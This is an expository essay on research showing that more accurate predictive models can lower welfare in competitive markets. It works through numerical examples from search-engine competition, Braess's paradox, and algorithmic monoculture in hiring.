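# When more accurate AI models leave users collectively worse off in competitive markets

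## Accuracy, welfare and the markets in question

Developers usually judge a predictive model in isolation, by counting how often it is right on test cases. But most models are used in markets where several firms offer predictions to the public or act on predictions about the public. In such a market, every firm's model can become more accurate while the people in the market end up worse off in total. Computer scientists have shown how this can happen in search and recommendation, hiring, and pricing. In game-theoretic terms, a better model changes each firm's incentives, and the firms' combined responses can harm people more than the extra accuracy helps them.

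*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) includes a numerical example with two platforms, which each license one AI model, and two equally large groups of users, A and B, who go to whichever platform serves them better. Model 1 has a quality score of 0.90 with group A and 0.35 with group B. Model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80. One platform takes model 1 and attracts group A, the other takes model 2 and attracts group B, and the average user gets (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85. Then a third model becomes available. Its average over both groups is 0.84, better than model 2's 0.825 and far better than model 1's 0.625, and both platforms switch to it. Each platform now runs a model with a higher average score than its old one, but the average user gets only 0.84 because users can no longer choose the model that suits their group. The drop is only 0.01, and Wei and colleagues offer the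 example only as a counterexample to the idea that more models always help.

### The terms

A *predictor* is any rule that takes what a firm knows about a case and returns a guess. Suppose a search engine receives the query "mercury" and must put either the planet or the metal at the top of the page, and that 70 of every 100 people who type the word want the planet. The engine's rule for choosing is its predictor. The *representation* is the information available to the rule. Here that is the word alone or, in a richer version, the word plus the user's last ten searches.

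The *Bayes risk* is the lowest error rate that any single predictor could reach with a given representation. If the engine sees only the search word, its best rule is to show the planet every time. That fails 30 people in 100, so the Bayes risk is 0.3. If the engine also saw earlier searches, it could recognise some of the chemists, and the Bayes risk would fall. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, use Bayes risk to measure how good a representation is. They are interested in the growth of AI models, because more parameters and data generally produce better representations.

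Now suppose two engines compete for users. Users choose the engine that answers their query correctly, and pick at random when both are right or both are wrong. If both engines show the planet, each wins 50 users in 100. An engine that switched to the metal would win only the 30 who want it, so neither switches. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own.

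The *social loss* is the share of users who end up with a wrong prediction after choosing among all the providers. At the equilibrium just described it is 0.3, the same as with a single engine. If one engine showed the planet and the other showed the metal, every user would find the right page on one of them and the social loss would be zero. The social loss therefore depends on how the predictors differ from one another, while the Bayes risk concerns one predictor alone. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the social loss can rise while the Bayes risk falls.

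The *price of anarchy* measures how much welfare a market loses when everyone pursues their own interest. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, define it as the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. If welfare means the number of users who get the right page, the two engines could serve 100 but in fact serve 70, so the price of anarchy is 100/70, or about 1.43. A value of 1 would mean that self-interest causes no loss of welfare.

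### Who chooses whom

The search engines, like recommendation services and AI assistants, compete in a market where users choose among predictors. Variety among providers is valuable because a user who gets a bad answer from one can try another. In the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, a provider's payoff is its market share. The shares always add up to one, so changing the predictors cannot change the providers' total payoff. Welfare here means users' welfare, which depends only on whether they get correct predictions, not on prices or the effort of switching. The model also assumes that users can tell, at least roughly, which provider is right for them, which is plausible for a song recommendation but much less so for a medical question.

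In hiring and lending, firms use predictors to choose people. Applicants cannot choose the algorithm that ranks them, and often do not know which one it is. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied this case for employers in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. (This is Jon Kleinberg; the price-of-anarchy paper is by Robert Kleinberg.) *Monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, each candidate has the same value to every employer, but no employer can observe it directly. Social welfare is the sum of the employers' utilities, which equals the total value of the people hired.

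Under that definition, if there are exactly as many jobs as candidates, everybody is hired and the total never varies, so the question of the price of anarchy becomes trivial, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe. The total counts applicants only by their value to the employers who hire them. Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge this and treat the risk that an applicant is rejected by every employer as a separate harm, which a gain in average quality need not offset. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), most earlier research took the employer's perspective, asking whether an algorithm reflects the employer's preferences, cuts costs and complies with discrimination law. But whether a person has a job at all depends on the combined decisions of many employers.

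A user who gets poor results from one search engine can switch to a better one, but a rejected applicant can only apply again and wait for another firm to decide. Readers can easily misapply conclusions from one of these markets to the other, because research on both discusses "welfare" and raises concerns about firms using similar models. Some markets have features of both. A lender predicts who will repay, and a borrower with two offers then chooses between them. A seller predicts what a customer would pay, and the customer can compare the price with a rival's. In those cases the welfare of both consumers and firms matters, and their interests often conflict.

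### Braess's paradox

The standard model of a local improvement that makes an equilibrium worse comes from road traffic. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and each takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The drivers split evenly between the routes, because if one were faster, some drivers would switch to it. Each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

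The authorities now build a short road between A and B that takes practically no time to cross. The first driver to try Start–A–B–End needs about 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes and saves 25. Others follow until all 4,000 drivers are using both narrow roads, and the trip then takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver gains by going back to an old route alone, since either one now takes 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Everyone's trip is 15 minutes longer than before the new road opened, and everyone would gain if it closed.

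The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the effect in 1968. In his example, translated into English in *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), six vehicles each need 83 units of time without the extra link and 92 with it. On his web page *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess calls this a counterintuitive situation rather than a real paradox, and attributes it to the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum.

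Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) explain in *The Braess Paradox* that the effect arises only when drivers choose their own routes; a central controller would leave the new link in Braess's example empty. In that example, the effect also occurs only when traffic is between 2.58 and 8.89 vehicles. Below that range everyone takes the new link and nobody is worse off, and above it nobody takes the link. Suitable tolls restore the better traffic pattern even with the link open. Closing some real streets has seemed to speed up traffic, as with 42nd Street in New York on Earth Day in 1990. But many of these reports come from the popular press, and on real roads it is hard to control how many people drive or to measure their travel times.

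Kleinberg and Raghavan themselves draw the comparison with hiring. Employers correspond to the drivers, and a more accurate shared algorithm corresponds to the new road. Each employer gains by adopting the algorithm, yet both can end up with worse hires than if it had never existed. The comparison fits closely because the employers who choose the algorithm also bear the loss. It fits less closely in a search market, where providers choose and users bear the loss, so the providers may have no reason of their own to want the old arrangement back.

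### How better predictions do harm

More accurate predictions can leave users worse off in several ways. Providers may all choose the answer that suits the majority, leaving nobody to serve users with minority needs. Firms may all adopt the same model because it is the best choice for each of them individually. Models that share data or components may make correlated errors, so that several firms misjudge the same person. Sellers who know their customers better may have less need to compete on price.

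Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right, so agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated. Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, count algorithms as correlated only when their errors coincide more often than those of independent algorithms would. If two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of the questions but are both wrong on only 1%. If they are both wrong on 6%, their errors are correlated, and a person who goes to the second model for another opinion gets less protection than if the errors were independent.

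Prices can rise or fall as a result. Jo and colleagues prove, in a model of two sellers who offer discounts based on an algorithm's prediction, that consumers do worse as the sellers' errors become more correlated. That result concerns correlation, whereas Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, study sellers moving from one price for everybody to personalised prices. They find that consumers gain if the market already reaches most potential buyers, for instance because production costs are low or there are many firms. If it reaches few of them, consumers lose and firms gain.

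Much of the theory concerns two opposing effects that Kleinberg and colleagues describe in the literature on monoculture. Shared algorithmic advice is typically more accurate, which tends to raise welfare, but also less varied, which tends to lower it. Which effect is larger depends on the market, and measuring accuracy captures only the first.

### Worse than what, and for whom

Any claim that a better model does harm needs a baseline, and the main papers use different ones. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare equilibria with poorer and better representations, keeping the providers and the number of users the same. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare two employers who share an algorithm with the same two employers using separate, less accurate human evaluators. Jo and colleagues hold accuracy fixed and raise only the correlation. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the worst equilibrium with the best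 outcome that any choice of advice could bring. They prove that the price of anarchy is at most 2 in a broad class of hiring markets, which means the employers together always get at least half the value of that best outcome. This bound doesn't show whether a particular market was better off before the algorithm was introduced.

The effect of a more accurate model on users can also change once sellers react to it. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) tested AI buyers in a simulated market with two sellers. Buyers with a calculator picked the best offer 84% of the time, against 69% in a condition that relied on disclosure, and with the offers fixed the calculator also left consumers with more surplus. When the sellers could adapt their pricing and presentation to the buyer, consumers had more surplus in the disclosure condition. The 84% average doesn't show which offers buyers still get wrong,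 and those may be the offers that sellers find profitable to make. The game was finite and artificial, and real sellers might adjust differently.

Consumers can be worse off even when total welfare is unchanged. In one simulated market in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), every seller offers the same good and total welfare stays the same whatever the price. Consumers received 95% of that welfare with some pricing agents and 15% with another.

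*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) analyses a decision-maker who depends on interested parties for information. Competition among those parties can make decisions more accurate but lower total welfare, provided the parties' own stakes are real gains and losses to society rather than transfers. In that case, a regulator who cares about the decision-maker has a reason to favour competition, while one who cares about total welfare may have a reason to oppose it.

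In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the fear that a shared hiring algorithm will leave more people without jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and every job is filled, ten people go without, whether the employers share one algorithm or each use their own, though probably not the same ten. More people are rejected under the shared algorithm if we assume that each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that, in that case, the market with separate algorithms has more jobs.

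## Theory: providers who compete for users

A firm that wants to win customers will sometimes choose a less accurate predictor over a more accurate one. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz illustrated this in *Best Response Regression* (2017) with two property experts who publish estimates of flat prices. One expert fits a straight line of price against size by least squares, the standard method, which minimizes the average squared error. Her rival studies her past estimates alongside the actual sale prices and draws a line that comes closer than hers to the true price for most flats but misses badly on a few. If customers prefer whoever came closer on their own flat, the rival wins most of them. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz wrote algorithms that find such lines, and on a dataset of Boston house prices these algorithms beat standard regression methods in up to 70% of cases.

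*Regression Equilibrium* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2019) lets any number of firms compete. Each user has a tolerance, and regards a prediction as accurate if it misses by no more than that. The user pays one unit of money to a firm chosen at random from those that were accurate, or pays nobody if none were. For any finite sample of users, there is an equilibrium in which each firm settles on one predictor. The proof uses a *potential function*, a single number for the whole market that changes by exactly as much as a firm's payoff does whenever that firm alone switches predictor. On a finite sample this number can't rise forever, so if firms switch one at a time to predictors that raise their own payoffs, they eventually stop switching. An equilibrium of this kind is no longer guaranteed if users pay only the most accurate firm.

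Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz wanted to know how a firm should choose its predictor. Jagadeesan and colleagues built on their model to find out what happens to users when every firm gets better information.

### The model

The market has m ≥ 2 providers. Each user has features x, which all the providers see, and a correct answer y, which they don't. Each provider chooses a predictor, and a user's loss is 0 if its answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. The chance that a user picks a given provider is proportional to e^(−loss/c), a standard formula in economics for choices made with some error. A larger c means more error-prone users. For most of their proofs, Jagadeesan and colleagues let c shrink to zero. Users then choose at random among the providers that give them the right answer, or among all providers if none does.

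Providers compete for market share. Real firms might do this by testing product variants on live users or by collecting data on the kinds of customers their rivals serve badly.

The proofs also assume that x can take only a finite number of values and that a provider may choose any rule, so its answer at one x doesn't restrict its answer at another. The competition therefore splits into separate contests, one for each x, and a set of predictors is an equilibrium exactly when its answers at each x are an equilibrium of that contest. A potential function much like the one in *Regression Equilibrium* shows that an equilibrium always exists.

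### An example with three providers

Jagadeesan and colleagues give an example with three providers and two possible answers, one right for 60% of users and the other for 40%. To apply it to the "mercury" search, suppose 1,000 people type the word and can choose among three engines, and that 600 want the planet and 400 the metal. The engines receive only the word. The best single predictor shows everyone the planet and is wrong for 400 people, so the Bayes risk is 0.4.

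If all three engines show the planet, each gets a third of the users. An engine that switches to the metal gets all 400 people who want it, so one engine will switch. The table gives each engine's share of the users for every way three engines can split between the more popular and less popular answers.

| Engines giving popular / unpopular answer | Users split 60/40 | Users split 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
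| 3 / 0 | 33.3% each | 33.3% each |
| 2 / 1 | popular 30% each, unpopular 40% | popular 40% each, unpopular 20% |
| 1 / 2 | popular 60%, unpopular 20% each | popular 80%, unpopular 10% each |
| 0 / 3 | 33.3% each | 33.3% each |

When 60% of users want the planet and 40% want the metal, the equilibrium has two engines showing the planet and one showing the metal. The metal engine's share of users would fall from 40% to 33.3% if it switched to the planet, and a planet engine's share would fall from 30% to 20% if it switched to the metal. In every other arrangement, at least one engine would gain by switching. If all three show the planet, any of them can go from 33.3% to 40%. If two show the metal, either can go from 20% to 30%, and if all three do, any of them can go from 33.3% to 60%. At the equilibrium, every user can find the right page on at least one engine, so the social loss is 0.

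Now suppose the engines can also see a user's earlier searches, which sort the 1,000 people into two groups of 500. In the chemistry group, 300 want the metal and 200 the planet. In the astronomy group, 400 want the planet and 100 the metal. The best single predictor shows the metal to the chemistry group and the planet to the astronomy group. It shows the wrong result to 200 + 100 = 300 people, so the Bayes risk falls to 0.3.

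The chemistry group splits 60/40 again, this time in favor of the metal. Two engines show it the metal and one shows it the planet, so everybody in the group finds the right page. The astronomy group splits 80/20 in favor of the planet. If all three engines show it the planet, each gets 33.3% of the group, and an engine that switched to the metal would get only 20%. In any other arrangement, an engine showing the metal would gain by switching to the planet. Its share would rise from 20% to 33.3% if it were the only engine showing the metal, from 10% to 40% if it were one of two, and from 33.3% to 80% if it were one of three. So no engine shows the metal to the astronomy group, the 100 people in it who want the metal can't find it, and the social loss rises from 0 to 0.1.

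Without search histories, two engines were right for 600 people and one for 400. With them, two are right for 700 and one for 600. The average engine's accuracy rises from 53% to 67%, but the proportion of users who find the right page falls from 100% to 90%. The users who lose out are those whose search history suggests something other than what they want. Without the histories, they were part of a minority of 400, which was large enough to sustain one engine. Now they are a minority of 100 inside the astronomy group, and an engine gains more from a third of that group than from serving them.

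### When a minority is too small to serve

Among users with features x, let α be the share who need the less common of the two answers. A single provider that gives them all the more common answer is wrong for this share, so the average of α over all users is the Bayes risk.

Suppose all m providers give the popular answer at x. Each then has a 1/m share of users. A provider that switches wins the share α who need the other answer, so switching increases its share only if α is greater than 1/m.

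If α is less than 1/m, the only equilibrium is for every provider to give the popular answer. If a provider gives the less common answer while at least one rival gives the popular one, it gets at most α of the users, but it would get at least 1/m by switching. If all providers then gave the popular answer, each would get exactly 1/m. If some still gave the less common answer, at most m − 1 providers would share the majority, who make up more than (m − 1)/m of the users, so each would get more than 1/m. If all m providers started with the less common answer, any one of them could switch and win the whole majority.

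If α is greater than 1/m, the providers can't all agree on the popular answer, because one of them would leave. They can't all agree on the less common answer either. Since an equilibrium exists, it must contain both answers, and every user with features x can find a provider that is right. The social loss at x is therefore α below the threshold and zero above it. Over the whole market,

social loss = average of α × [1 if α < 1/m, otherwise 0].

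The Bayes risk is the same average without the condition. When α equals 1/m, both kinds of equilibrium exist, and the loss at x can be 0 or 1/m.

Better features can therefore raise or lower the social loss. Reducing α helps users if it is already below 1/m, but if better features take α from above 1/m to below it, users lose an alternative they had before. Suppose there are ten providers and all users look alike, so x has only one value. As α falls from 0.5, the social loss stays at zero until α reaches 0.1, jumps to almost 0.1, and then shrinks along with α. With three providers, the jump comes earlier, at one third, and is larger. With two equally popular providers, there is no jump, because the threshold is one half and a minority cannot be larger than that. Both providers always give the popular answer, so the social loss equals the Bayes risk and better features always help.

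The effect also occurs when users don't all look alike. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider a single noisy measurement that tends to be high for users who need one answer and low for users who need the other, with a 60/40 split overall. If the measurement is almost pure noise, α is close to 0.4 nearly everywhere, and three providers cover both answers. If there is no noise, nobody makes mistakes. The social loss is near zero at both extremes and positive in between, so it must rise at some point as the measurement improves. They find a similar rise when they give the providers more features instead of cleaner ones, and in simulations with simpler predictors, noisier users and real images.

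In these markets, users benefit because providers make different mistakes, although no provider intends this benefit. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) also relies on differences between providers, but in their aims instead of their mistakes.

### More than two answers

When there are more than two possible answers, as when a music service chooses among many genres, Jagadeesan and colleagues can bound the social loss but can no longer calculate it exactly. Some provider will always offer any answer that more than 1/m of the users at x need. If none did, at least one of the m providers would have a share of 1/m or less, since the shares add up to one, and that provider would gain by switching to that answer.

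No provider offers an answer that fewer than k/m of the users need, where k is the accuracy of the best single guess at whichever x is hardest to predict. A provider offering such a rare answer would gain by switching to the most common one, because it would get at least k/m of the users even if it had to share those who need that answer with every other provider. When the share of users who need an answer is between k/m and 1/m, the bounds don't determine whether any provider offers it.

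In one example from the paper, two rare answers each suit a share α of users, and a common answer suits the rest. With five providers and α at 0.22, each rare answer's share is above the threshold of 0.2, so some provider offers it. The Bayes risk is 0.44 and the social loss is zero. If better features reduce α to 0.09, the Bayes risk falls to 0.18, but no provider offers either rare answer and the social loss rises to 0.18.

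Competition can leave several small minorities unserved at once. Suppose 60% of listeners want pop, 8% want each of five other genres, and there are five services. If all five recommend pop, each gets 20% of the listeners. A service that switched to jazz would get the 8% who want jazz and a fifth of the 32% whom no service caters to, or 14.4% in all. So every service keeps recommending pop, and 40% of listeners are not recommended the music they want. They could look for it themselves, but this takes a lot of effort when there are many genres, and Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that a genre no service recommends may be effectively out of reach.

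### Providers with unequal reputations

When two services are equally good, people tend to choose the better-known one. Jagadeesan and colleagues model this by giving each provider a reputation and having users break ties in proportion to it. They solve the case of two providers and two possible answers. When both providers give the same answer, the smaller provider gets a share w of the users, where w is its reputation, and the larger one gets 1 − w.

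If α is less than w, both providers give the popular answer and the social loss is α, as before. If α is greater than w, the smaller provider wants to differ from the larger one, because it gets more users by winning only the minority than from its share of a tie. The larger provider wants to match the smaller one, because it wins most ties. No fixed pair of answers satisfies both, so the equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, meaning that each provider chooses its answer at random with fixed probabilities. The larger provider gives the popular answer with probability (1 − w − α)/(1 − 2w) and the smaller with probability (α − w)/(1 − 2w). The social loss is the product of these two probabilities.

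For example, if w is 0.2 and α is 0.3, the larger provider gives the popular answer five times in six, the smaller provider gives it one time in six, and the social loss is 5/36, or about 0.14. If better features reduce α to 0.19, both providers always give the popular answer and the loss rises to 0.19. So the effect can occur with only two providers if one is better known, but it seems to be less common in that case. When Jagadeesan and colleagues repeated their calculations on noisy measurements and added features, this time with two unequal providers, the social loss fell steadily as the features improved.

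### How large the loss can be

With two answers and equal reputations, the social loss can never exceed the Bayes risk, because its formula adds up only some of the terms in the Bayes risk. Each of those terms is below 1/m, so the loss is too. It affects less than a third of users with three providers, and less than a tenth with ten. As prediction becomes perfect, α goes to zero everywhere and so does the loss. The 1/m limit doesn't hold when there are many answers. In the music example, 40% of listeners lose out in a market of five services, where 1/m is 20%.

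In this model, better features can leave users worse off than they were in an earlier competitive market, but not worse off than they would be with a single provider offering a single predictor. In the search example, a lone engine with access to search histories would fail 300 people, while the three competing engines together fail 100. Adding providers lowers the threshold, which helps users or at least does them no harm. In the model of Wei and colleagues, however, where a platform earns more from users it serves better, an extra platform can lower users' welfare, and the platforms may keep switching models in a cycle and never reach an equilibrium in which each keeps to one model.

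The comparison with a monopoly also changes if the monopolist can offer more than one product. *Broadcasting, advertising finance and the rationale for public broadcasting* (Anderson, Kind and Schjelderup, 2006) illustrates a 1952 analysis by Steiner with 700,000 viewers who like game shows and 300,000 who like opera. Two competing stations both air game shows, because half of the larger audience is more than all of the smaller one. A monopolist that owned both stations would gain no viewers from a second game show, so it would air game shows on one and opera on the other. Likewise, a company that ran all the search engines might show the metal on one of them if people who never found what they wanted would otherwise stop searching.

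### Which assumptions matter

Jagadeesan and colleagues justify the assumption that users can recognise the right provider by noting that people can try several and compare. In their simulations with artificial data they set c to 0.3, which makes a user about 28 times as likely to pick a provider that is right as one that is wrong. They do not calculate how users' mistakes change the value of α above which a provider first leaves the popular answer, but it follows from the choice formula. With three providers, this threshold is 0.33 if users are perfectly discerning, about 0.34 at c = 0.3, and about 0.42 at c = 1, where a provider that is right is only 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that is wrong.

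As users get worse at choosing, the threshold approaches one half, because providers gain little from serving a minority that won't notice. All providers then give the popular answer regardless of their features, and users benefit when prediction improves. The harm therefore occurs in markets where users choose well, because only there did they benefit from variety in providers' answers.

In the model, users also choose a provider separately for each case. Someone looking for a single web page can easily do that, but someone who pays for one AI assistant and asks it hundreds of different questions cares about its average accuracy. If everyone asked a similar mix of questions, everyone would want the assistant with the best average, and providers would all aim for that whether their information was good or bad, so better information could not reduce variety. The effect therefore requires users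 who can switch from case to case or whose needs are consistently unusual, and providers that give one answer at a time. A results page that listed both the planet and the metal would serve all 1,000 people in the example, however small the minority.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also assume that every provider sees the same features. They have in mind firms that adapt the same pretrained model in different ways, so an improvement in the underlying model reaches all of them at once. In other markets, firms get their information separately. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) studies two platforms whose recommendations depend partly on data from their users.

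The search example also shows what can happen if only one engine improves, a case that the 2023 paper leaves for future work. Suppose one engine sees people's search histories and the other two still see only the word. The informed engine shows the metal to the chemistry group and the planet to the astronomy group. A rival that showed everyone the metal would have to share the people in the chemistry group who want the metal with the informed engine, and would get 250 users. It gets about 267 if it shows everyone the planet instead. So both uninformed engines show the planet, the informed one gets about 467 users, and none of the three can do better by changing. The 100 people in the astronomy group who want the metal are again left out, and the social loss is again 0.1. In this example, one engine's improvement is enough to cause the harm, and that engine gains many users as a result.

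The absence of prices may matter more. In the model, a provider can only choose its predictor. Anderson and colleagues show how prices can change the result in broadcasting, where the advertisements viewers sit through act as the price of free television. If two stations air the same kind of programme, they compete by cutting advertisements until neither makes a profit. Each would do better with an audience of its own, so they choose different programmes. But this leaves viewers with more advertisements. In the broadcasting model, a station with an audience to itself shows so many that half of its potential viewers switch off.

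By the same reasoning, search engines that charged for their answers might not all show the astronomy group the planet. It is harder to say whether users would gain overall. In *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, Anderson and Coate (2005) find that letting stations charge viewers may reduce the total welfare of viewers, advertisers and broadcasters. They also distrust older conclusions about which programmes a market will supply, because the earlier work took the amount and price of advertising as fixed. The same objection applies to a model of prediction in which all users are worth the same to every provider and pay nothing.

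### If users can leave

In the model, users still choose a provider when every provider fails them. The 100 unlucky members of the astronomy group keep using the search engines, and each engine gets a third of them. Such users might instead give up, as they do in *Regression Equilibrium*. The following derivation, which is not in the paper by Jagadeesan and colleagues, assumes that they give up but otherwise keeps the paper's model with two answers and equal reputations.

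If all m providers give the popular answer, they now share only the users who need it, so each gets (1 − α)/m. A provider that switches gets α, as before. Switching pays if

α > (1 − α)/m, which means mα > 1 − α, and therefore α > 1/(m + 1).

Below this threshold, no provider gives the less common answer. A provider that did would have at most α of the users. By switching, it would share the majority with at most m − 1 others and get at least (1 − α)/m, which is more. Above the threshold, the providers can't all give the popular answer. They can't all give the less common one either, because one that switched would get 1 − α instead of α/m. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's proof that an equilibrium exists covers this rule, so in equilibrium some providers must give each answer. If people who leave count as having received a wrong answer, the social loss is the average of α over the cases where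 α is below 1/(m + 1).

With two providers the threshold is now one third instead of one half, so better features can harm users even in a market of two equally popular firms. This happens with the numbers from the three-engine example. When two engines see only the word, one shows the planet and gets 600 users, and the other shows the metal and gets 400. The metal engine would get 300 if it switched, and the planet engine 200. Once they see search histories, they still give different answers to the chemistry group, where the minority is 40%. Both show the planet to the astronomy group, where each gets 200 users and would get only 100 by switching to the metal. The Bayes risk falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the social loss rises from 0 to 0.1, as with three engines. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) also let unserved users leave. In *A Market for Accuracy*, they derive an equivalent cut-off for two providers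 when both answers are equally common, and observe the effect in trained classifiers.

The two television stations follow the same rule, because 30% is less than a third and viewers who find no opera don't watch a game show instead. Anderson and colleagues add an example in which 70% of radio listeners want rock, 20% want country and 10% want opera. If there are three stations or fewer, they all play rock. With four, one plays country, but opera is certain to be played only when there are ten.

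When users can leave, the providers share the loss, as the drivers do in Braess's road network. When every user has to pick a provider, the providers as a group lose nothing if users are worse off. In the example with two engines and users who leave, the engines had 1,000 users between them before they saw the search histories and 900 afterwards. Neither engine would gain by winning back the missing 100, because showing the astronomy group results about the metal would lose it 200 other users.

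## Theory: employers who adopt the same ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that employers who share an algorithm can hire worse people on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgment it replaces. This can happen without any shock, whereas early warnings about monoculture mostly concerned unusual events. For example, a change in the economy might make every lender's shared model fail at once, just as one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that plants a single crop.

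The employer that hires second bears the loss. If it uses the same ranking as the firm that hired first, its top candidate has always been hired already, whereas with its own ranking that candidate may still be available.

### Two firms and two kinds of ranking

In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either asks its own human evaluator to rank the candidates or buys a ranking from an algorithm vendor. The human evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but the vendor sends every client the same ranking. After both firms have chosen a ranking method, one is picked at random to hire first, and candidates accept any offer. The first firm hires the top candidate on its list, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available.

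The theorem needs two conditions. The *preference for the first position* concerns two independent rankings of equal accuracy. When they disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either ranking must be worth more, on average, than the person that the same ranking puts second:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0,

where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first and second names in one ranking and σ₁ is the value of the first name in the other. This amounts to saying that the firm hiring second does better with a ranking of its own than with its rival's, if both are equally accurate. When the rankings agree on the top name, the firm gets a second-placed candidate either way. When they disagree, its own ranking gives it a first-placed candidate instead. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has two posts to fill. It can hire the top two names from one meeting, or hire one person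 and meet again the next day to rank the others afresh. Under this condition, the extra meeting is worthwhile.

The *preference for weaker competition* means that the firm hiring second does better, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though they would hire better people in total if both kept their human evaluators. Adopting this algorithm is a *strictly dominant strategy*, meaning it gives a firm a higher expected payoff whatever the other firm does.

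### The proof

Let U_A and U_H be the expected value of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm and a human evaluator, respectively. Let U_AH be the expected value of the second firm's hire when the first firm uses the algorithm and the second uses a human evaluator. U_AA, U_HA and U_HH are defined the same way, with the first firm's choice written first. Each firm is equally likely to hire first, so its expected payoff is the average of its expected values from hiring first and hiring second.

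If the rival uses a human evaluator, a firm does better with the algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, and its errors are independent of the rival's, so it helps whether the firm hires first or second.

If the rival uses the algorithm, adopting it too pays only if

U_A + U_AA > U_H + U_AH.

When the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the human evaluators, U_A equals U_H, and the first condition makes U_AA smaller than U_AH, so the firm prefers its own evaluator. When the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. The payoffs change continuously with accuracy, so at some accuracy in between, the firm's payoffs from the two options are equal.

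At that point, if both firms use the algorithm, the total value of their hires is U_A + U_AA, which equals U_H + U_AH. If both used human evaluators, it would be U_H + U_HH. The second condition makes U_HH larger than U_AH, so the firms would together do better with human evaluators. A very slight improvement in the algorithm makes each firm strictly prefer it, even though they would still do better together with human evaluators.

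The second condition matters because each adopter harms its rival. A firm with a better ranking leaves weaker candidates for the firm that hires after it, and has no reason to consider that loss.

### An example with three candidates

The following example is not in the paper but uses one of its ranking models, the *Mallows model*. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by a number φ between 0 and 1, so a smaller φ means a more accurate ranking. Suppose Ana is worth 2 to either firm, Ben 1 and Carl 0, and φ is 0.5 for the human evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm.

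| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability, human | Probability, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carl | 0 | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| Ana, Carl, Ben | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Ana, Carl | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Carl, Ana | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| Carl, Ana, Ben | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| Carl, Ben, Ana | 3 | 4.8% | 4.0% |

A human evaluator puts Ana first in 4 cases out of 7, Ben in 2 and Carl in 1. If both firms use humans, the firm that hires first therefore gets (4/7) × 2 + (2/7) × 1 = 1.429 on average. What the other firm gets depends on who has gone:

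- If Ana has gone, its evaluator prefers Ben to Carl two times in three, and the average hire is worth 0.667.
- If Ben has gone, its evaluator prefers Ana to Carl 16 times in 21, and the average is 1.524.
- If Carl has gone, its evaluator prefers Ana to Ben two times in three, and the average is 1.667.

Weighting these by 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 gives 1.054. Before the firms know who will go first, each expects the average of 1.429 and 1.054, which is 1.241.

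If both firms use the algorithm, the first to hire gets 1.472, because the algorithm is better at finding Ana. The second gets the algorithm's second-ranked candidate, who is worth exactly 1 on average. Each firm therefore expects the average of the two, 1.236. The same method gives the payoffs when only one firm adopts the algorithm.

| A firm's expected payoff | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
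|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 it would get if both used human evaluators. The firms' total is highest, at 2.505, when only one uses the algorithm, although the firm that keeps its human evaluator gets slightly less than 1.241. The total falls below its original level only when the second firm also adopts the algorithm.

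The example also shows why an independent ranking helps the firm that hires second. If the first firm hired Ana or Carl, a new human ranking is no more likely than the first firm's human ranking to put the other two in the right order. It is more likely to do so if the first firm hired Ben. A ranking that wrongly puts Ben first also puts Carl above Ana one time in three, while a new ranking does so only 5 times in 21.

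The harm occurs only if the algorithm is a little better than the human evaluators, who put Ana first 57.1% of the time here. If the algorithm puts her first more often than that but less than about 59.3% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which only one firm adopts it, and the total value of the hires rises. Between about 59.3% and 60.5%, both firms adopt it and both do worse than if they had used humans, by at most 0.8%. Above about 60.5%, both adopt it and both do better than with humans.

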